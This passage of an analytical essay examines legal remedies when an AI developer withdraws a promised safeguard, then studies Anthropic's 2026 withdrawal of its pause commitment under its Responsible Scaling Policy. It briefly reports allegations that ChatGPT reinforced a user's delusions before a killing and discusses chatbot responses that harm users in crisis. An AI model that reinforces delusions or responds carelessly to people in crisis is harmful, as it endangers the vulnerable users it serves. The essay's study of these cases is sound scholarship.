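The 10% estimate of the promise's value needs evidence. Economists often use surveys that ask customers to choose between versions of a product with different features and prices. If people were as willing to pay $18 a month without crisis routing as $20 with it, the promise was worth 10% of the price. The Anthropic case allows a more direct comparison. On the plaintiffs' figures, the $200 plan gave as much weekly use as six Pro plans, which would cost $120 at $20 each, so customers overpaid by $80 a month. Anthropic could fairly answer that the plan's longer sessions are also worth something.

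Reliance damages would put the user back where she was before she acted on the promise. If she gave up three months of a rival subscription at $20 a month, she lost $60. By July she had received half the protection she switched for, so a court might award only $30. She could not combine all of these remedies, because a $120 refund already includes the $12 of lost value.

### How mass arbitration changes the developer's costs

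A developer that owes a million subscribers $12 each owes $12 million in total, but almost nobody would pay a $30 filing fee to recover $12. A class action avoids this problem by combining the claims. If the lawyers took a quarter, which is a common share, subscribers would split $9 million before administrative costs. A developer that bans class actions can expect to keep nearly all of the $12 million.

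Lawyers have responded to bans on class actions by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once. Companies usually agree to pay most of the fees for each case so that customers can afford to bring one. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 of its couriers. At $1,900 each, the fees came to about $9.5 million before any of the couriers' claims were decided.

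Suppose 10,000 of the million subscribers each file a claim for $12. The claims total $120,000, but at DoorDash's rate the developer would owe $19 million in fees. Even if it expected to win, it would spend far less by offering each claimant $100, or $1 million in total. The threat of fees gives customers some bargaining power, but it is almost as effective for bad claims as for good ones.

OpenAI's terms reduce this pressure. If the same or similar lawyers file 25 or more similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company groups them in batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. The 10,000 claims would become 200 batches. At a hypothetical $10,000 per batch, the developer would pay $2 million, far less than $19 million but still about 17 times the amount in dispute. Either side can also insist on an individual settlement conference with each claimant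 beforehand, which could make 10,000 claims very slow to bring.

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce Ticketmaster's mass arbitration rules, partly because the results of a few test cases could bind customers who had no chance to be heard in them. OpenAI's batch arbitration looks fairer, since each claimant is part of the hearing that decides her claim.

Amazon gave up arbitration in 2021 after facing about 75,000 demands over recordings made by its Echo speakers. It brought arbitration back in August 2026, together with a ban on class actions (Adlin, 2026, *Amazon Revives Arbitration Clause, Bars Class Actions*).

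### Deleting chats and models

Money is a poor remedy for the subscriber's January to June chats, because she wants the developer not to use them. She can partly prevent that use by deleting them. Anthropic, for example, does not use deleted conversations for future training. But she would lose the conversations, and deleting them does not change a model that the developer has already trained.

A court could order the developer to leave the chats out of future models, which would cost little and be fairly easy to check. An order to delete or retrain an existing model is much harder to get. Music publishers sued Anthropic for copyright infringement in 2023 and asked the court to stop it from training on their lyrics while the case continued. Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025, noting that having to retrain released models "could impose unforeseeable costs on Anthropic", according to TechTarget's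 *Anthropic's early lawsuit win pushes courts forward on fair use*. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2025) adds that the publishers had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later repair. If large publishers could not show this, one subscriber whose chats are a tiny part of the training data would find it very difficult.

Regulators have done better than individual users. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about facial recognition and had kept photos it had promised to delete. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with them.

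### Orders to restore a safeguard

The subscriber might most want a court to order the developer to restore crisis routing. Courts rarely order a company to keep running a service, because money is usually an adequate substitute and a judge would have to keep supervising the business.

The classic explanation of why courts rarely order a company to keep running a business comes from *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997). England's highest court refused to order Argyll to reopen a loss-making supermarket in Sheffield, although its lease required it to keep trading there until 2014. An order could have brought the parties back to court repeatedly to argue about whether Argyll was running the shop properly, with Argyll at risk of punishment for contempt each time. Trading at a loss might also have cost Argyll far more than the closure cost its landlord.

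To order a developer to restore crisis routing, a judge would have to decide how cautious the model must be and which messages count as a crisis. The order could also cost far more than one subscriber lost. If the cautious model cost $60,000 a month to run, restoring it until December would cost $360,000, compared with the subscriber's loss of $12. An order covering a million subscribers would be easier to justify, since their combined loss would be $12 million.

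Customers face a further obstacle in federal court. Tse dismissed Kahn's and Smith's claims for an order changing Anthropic's advertising because they knew about the problem, were still subscribers, and had not explained why compensation would be insufficient. Someone who wants a crisis safeguard restored has a stronger argument on compensation than someone who wants more usage, since money paid later would not help her during a crisis.

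The Supreme Court of California held in 2017 that companies can't make consumers completely give up the right to seek orders that protect the public. OpenAI's terms let users ask a court for such an order, but only after they finish arbitrating everything else. By then, the subscriber's one-year plan would probably be over.

### Claims for physical injury

A person who suffers physical harm may have a claim worth millions of dollars, so lawyers will often take the case for a share of the award. The injured person also doesn't need to show that the company made a promise, because negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care, and product liability depends on whether the product was defective. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions, can sue OpenAI on these grounds.

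A withdrawn promise can still be important evidence. Suppose the subscriber harms herself after a crisis conversation on 20 July and has $400,000 in medical bills and lost earnings. The old promise would help show that the developer knew such conversations needed special care and had a safer model available. The developer's records would show that it had stopped using that model 19 days earlier.

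She would still have to prove that the change caused her injury, as the Raine family must in their case against OpenAI. Suppose the cautious model responds well in 90 of every 100 test conversations and the general model in only 70, and that the general model also fails wherever the cautious one does. The cautious model would have avoided 20 of the general model's 30 bad responses. If she received one of those 30, there is a two-in-three chance that the old routing would have prevented it. Civil courts generally require proof that something is more likely than not, so that is enough for this step. But she must also show that the bad response led to the injury, and the developer would point to other possible causes in her life.

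The consumer terms matter less here than in a dispute over $12. A court would be reluctant to apply a $240 cap to a $400,000 injury, especially if the developer knew of the danger. If the user had died, her relatives could sue for their own losses, and in California her acceptance of the developer's terms would not usually require them to arbitrate.

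## Worked case: Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In the case of the invented subscriber, the developer made its promises to its chatbot's users, but Anthropic had made this one to the public. Most people who objected to the withdrawal followed AI safety closely, and few did so as customers.

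### The commitment from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had a framework of this kind. The policy sorted models into levels of danger and set the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level. Anthropic wrote that if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", where scaling means training larger and more capable models.

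The policy contained an exception from the start. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic first reserved it for an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was close to causing a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. If a rival "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and to press the US government to act.

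Anthropic also loosened several smaller rules in these years. It had promised to test its models fully every three months, finished one round three days late, and then extended the interval to six months. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next danger level by the time it built models at the current one. That May it decided its security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic admitted the missed deadline in its public list of the policy's versions (Anthropic 2026).

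In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force until the change, Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment" and said that it would not build or release a model that could do catastrophic damage without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The promise sounded firm, but a careful reader would have seen that Anthropic judged for itself whether the condition was met, that the promise had an exception in case rivals were careless, and that the company could rewrite the whole document.

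### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as an update to its "voluntary framework". The company now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved its most demanding commitments into the second group and dropped its commitment to pause. In exchange, it introduced Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety targets. The latest *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) describes these targets as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

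On biological weapons, Anthropic promises less than it recommends for all developers. If a model could replace the few world-leading specialists who know how to devise a new weapon, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal the model. It thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on the five-level scale of RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself promises only to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of request, and to tell policymakers about the most worrying threats.

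Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The old exception also applied only if a rival had already reached the danger threshold or was about to. Under the new policy, Anthropic can be the first to reach the threshold and still continue.

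Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can show that the catastrophic risk is contained. But several developers could easily be close together with at least one of them careless, and in that case Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a delay.

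Both promises depend on what counts as highly capable, and Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if automated research doubles the overall pace of AI progress. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company added that a steady overall pace does not count, however much AI is contributing. For example, if progress would otherwise have halved but AI research tools kept it at its old rate, the model would not meet this part of the definition. Anthropic argues that runaway progress would be unlikely in that case. This is sensible, but the change also makes the company's remaining promises to delay harder to trigger.

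Williams and Freund found that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. It kept its filters for dangerous requests, access controls and security measures, and now promises to maintain them whatever its rivals do. Claude's users were therefore no less protected on 25 February than they had been two days earlier. The change affected what Anthropic would do about later, more dangerous models.

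Zhu traced 69 commitments from the old version and found only nine without a material change. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 of the other 60 and strengthened the remaining four. It also added 26 commitments, for a total of 86 material changes. Of these, 58 (67%) were silent on the strict test and 27 (31%) on the lenient test. Each change counts equally, so the pause commitment has no more weight than a minor procedural rule.

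Anthropic explained its thinking at length but did not list the individual changes. It has published marked-up copies of several smaller revisions, but not of this one, its largest. It did not mention in its announcement that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits into its separate compliance framework.

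Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.0 it had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff, but version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 employees. Anthropic announced the change and gave the plausible reason that, as the company grew, some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. Still, it had narrowed one of its February protections in less than five months.

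### Anthropic's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Both points are accurate and would matter a lot in court. But Karnofsky accepts that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself to pause, and he says Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

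His other arguments concern whether the old promise was a good one. The company's main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. When the company announced the change, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, similarly told *Time* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

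Whether he is right depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier. Suppose, with invented figures, that rivals' models carry a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and Anthropic's add 0.5%, for a total of 2.5%. If losing Anthropic's research and example would raise the rivals' figure to 2.6%, a pause would make the world slightly more dangerous, but if the figure would rise only to 2.2%, a pause would make it safer. Nobody knows the real figures, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that its work does a lot of good.

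Karnofsky adds that a pause might not persuade anyone, because failing to prove that a model is safe is far from proving that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Over nine months later, after running a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused in those circumstances would mostly seem to be crying wolf. Williams and Freund are more hopeful, and suggest that a pause would have been a credible signal that could have prompted others to act.

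The third argument is that the old rules had begun to distort safety work. Karnofsky credits them with some successes, such as making Claude resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). That took cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without the policy. But the rules for the next level seemed to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to meet the standard in time without something like a pause, possibly lasting years. Staff therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed the threshold.

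On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the old policy's next threshold for automated research, which was the ability to fully do the job of a junior researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Karnofsky could be right that this shows the rule put too much pressure on a difficult judgement, and a critic could also be right that Anthropic dropped the rule just as it was about to become burdensome.

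### The critics' reasons

The best-known critics do not think Anthropic should have kept the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called it unworkable and agreed with abandoning it. He objects that Anthropic benefited from its employees' assurances that the policy was binding, which made people who worried about AI more willing to support the company or work there.

In a public exchange, someone complained that the original policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant that it drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. His original words are compatible with that, but few readers would have concluded from them that Anthropic could erase the lines.

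The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a company should face consequences for breaking a promise even if breaking it is the right decision, because otherwise its next promise means very little. He also worried that Anthropic had made it easier for others to say that restraint is pointless. Williams and Freund had a similar concern because many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Meta loosened its rule on high-risk models less than two months after Anthropic's withdrawal, though there is no evidence that it was following Anthropic's example.

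Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would keep releasing models almost regardless of the danger, and said he would publicly admit his mistake if it ever took an extended pause that seriously hurt the company. In November 2026 Anthropic came closer to such a pause than he had expected. It paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no incident had prompted the delay.

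Six weeks is a short pause but a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still rejects a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected that Amodei had not explained why Anthropic would notice in time. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without having promised to, but nobody outside the company could have required it.

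### Whether Anthropic was free to change its mind

Philosophers disagree about why promises bind, so they would disagree about whom Anthropic let down. T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that a promise binds because of the assurance it gives. If a man knows that a woman wants to be sure he will do something, deliberately assures her that he will, and both understand this, he must do it unless she releases him or he has a special justification. Warning her in good time that he won't is not enough, because he assured her that he would act, not that he would either act or warn her. On this view, Anthropic owed most to the people it had set out to reassure, including those who had asked its staff about the commitment. It made no promise of this kind to the many Claude subscribers who had never heard of the policy.

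Scanlon also describes duties that do not require a promise. People should take care not to give others false expectations that could lead to significant losses, and anyone who has carelessly done so should take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, often by giving a warning. This fits Karnofsky's account well, because he thinks Anthropic never meant to bind itself but is responsible for the impression that it had. The February announcement was a warning to anyone still deciding whether to trust the company, but it came too late for people who had already made decisions based on the old policy.

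Other philosophers emphasise reliance. Neil MacCormick argued in a 1972 paper, *Voluntary Obligations and Normative Powers*, that promisors are bound because they invite others to rely on them. P. S. Atiyah went further in *Promises, Morals and Law* (1981), arguing that a promise has little force if nobody has acted on it or given anything in return for it. Suppose a researcher turned down a job paying $50,000 a year more because she believed Anthropic would pause. Under this theory she would have a serious complaint, while someone who had only read the policy and approved of it would have almost none. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He does not name the pause commitment, but it is an obvious candidate.

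Under the reliance theory, a company nobody trusts owes less for breaking its word than a trusted one does, which is odd. Scanlon's theory partly avoids this because it bases the obligation on what the company set out to make people believe. Under either theory, the company owes little to an ordinary user who did not know about the promise.

A binding promise can lapse. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick listed the conditions under which common sense clearly holds people to their promises. These include that circumstances have not materially changed, that keeping the promise would not harm the person who received it, and that it would not demand a disproportionate sacrifice.

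Changed circumstances are a weak excuse for Anthropic's withdrawal. Karnofsky wrote that the lack of regulation was not a recent discovery, and that the rewrite was mainly about learning from design flaws. Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals take over, has not yet arisen. Discovering that a promise was badly designed is different from a change in circumstances, and it doesn't release the company, just as a builder who agrees to finish a house by June is still bound if the job turns out to be harder than he thought.

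Anthropic's argument about harm is stronger. If a lone pause would make the public less safe, keeping the promise would hurt the people it was meant to protect. But the person who receives a promise normally decides whether to release the person who made it. Someone who promises to drive a friend to hospital can't cancel just because he has decided, without asking her, that she would be better off at home. The public can't vote on a company's safety policy, but Anthropic could have published a draft, asked for objections, and put its case to governments before withdrawing the commitment.

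A pause of several years might also have ended Anthropic's chances of competing. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023, and a promise to pause even at a large sacrifice has little point if the sacrifice is an excuse for breaking it.

W. D. Ross's account of promises in *The Right and the Good* (1930) best describes the company's position. Ross argues that someone who rightly breaks a promise for a more important reason still had a duty to keep it, and should make it up to the other person somehow. The critics hold a similar view, that Anthropic can be right about the pause and still owe warning, explanation and some repair.

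### The legal routes

Users have almost no claim under contract law, because Anthropic's consumer terms did not make the policy part of the agreement and the company did not ask readers to do anything in return for the promise. An employee who joined because of the policy has a somewhat better argument, since her position resembles that of the managers in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*. Anthropic kept the commitment for nearly two and a half years, which may well be a reasonable time, but it gave the public no advance notice of the change, as the announcement and the new policy carry the same date. Her claim would still probably fail, because Anthropic had from the beginning reserved the power to revise the policy.

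Users were entitled to Anthropic's compliance with the old policy for each day it was in force. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold when Anthropic released it, the company would have owed the written safety case that the old policy required, even after rewriting the policy. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Users were not entitled to a pause in some later year, and no individual could have claimed one, because Anthropic had made that promise to everyone collectively.

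A consumer-law case would rest on the gap between the impression Anthropic gave of its policy and its power to revise that policy. Karnofsky's admission about that impression would help a regulator, although he was speaking for himself. The regulator would struggle to show that the promise affected many people's decisions to subscribe, and would find it even harder to show that Anthropic never intended to keep it. Openly ending a promise for the future is not deceptive. An unfairness claim would also be weak, because existing safeguards stayed in place and no one seems to have suffered a loss that a court could measure. The risk for Anthropic is in what it says now. Its sales staff would be making a false claim if they still told customers that it would pause whenever its safeguards fell short.

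SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks when Anthropic made the change. If the Responsible Scaling Policy was its legal framework, the company met the rule on modifications by publishing the new text and its reasons the same day. The statute does not require the reasons to be good. Anthropic would say that the statute applies to its separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead. thezvi complains that the company makes one submission for the law and a different one "for real". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, also reproduces a criticism by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Those uses matter because the dropped commitment covered training as well as release. Whichever framework the statute applies to, the change was probably lawful.

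### What Anthropic owed users and the public

Users were entitled to the protections they already had and an honest account of the new policy. Anthropic kept the protections and explained the main change honestly, but its account of the details was incomplete. A few subscribers may have paid for a year partly because of the pause commitment. Someone with five months left at $20 a month would have had $100 at stake. No law seems to have required refunds, but giving them to the few who asked would have been cheap and decent.

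The public had more at stake, because a catastrophe caused by a dangerous model would also harm people who have never used Claude. The six steps give a mixed result for this kind of change.

| Step | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| State the reason | Explained it at length, and admitted that competition was part of it |
| List each changed commitment | Described the main changes, but published no marked-up copy and left most changes silent on the strict test |
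| Give notice before the change | Announced it on the day it took effect, though before any pause was due |
| Limit the change to future dealings | Kept the safeguards on existing models |
| Offer an exit or the old version | Could not do this for a promise about training |
| Provide a substitute protection | Introduced Risk Reports and the Roadmap, which it largely assesses itself |

Anthropic's clearest failure was not giving advance notice. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the company could have published a draft 60 days ahead without much difficulty. Staff, customers and officials could then have objected while it was still deciding. Anthropic's rules did not require advance notice, and still don't. They require the board to approve a change after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company to publish the new version no later than the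 day it takes effect.

The substitutes for the pause commitment have produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company met its target of building an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on policy changes since the previous report, which makes revisions easier to follow. The company also plans to propose a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

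None of this replaces a rule for when to stop. Anthropic chose the jailbreak target and judged whether it had met it. It must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. Outside review of every report would have been a stronger substitute, although Anthropic says no well-established organisations do this kind of work yet.

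Repair is harder because Anthropic can't undo the career decisions people made under the old policy. It could say officially, as Karnofsky did in a personal post, that it was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. It could also promise 60 days' notice and a full list of changes before it weakens the policy again. Anthropic's argument against unilateral commitments does not apply to that promise, since a company can give notice whatever its rivals are doing.
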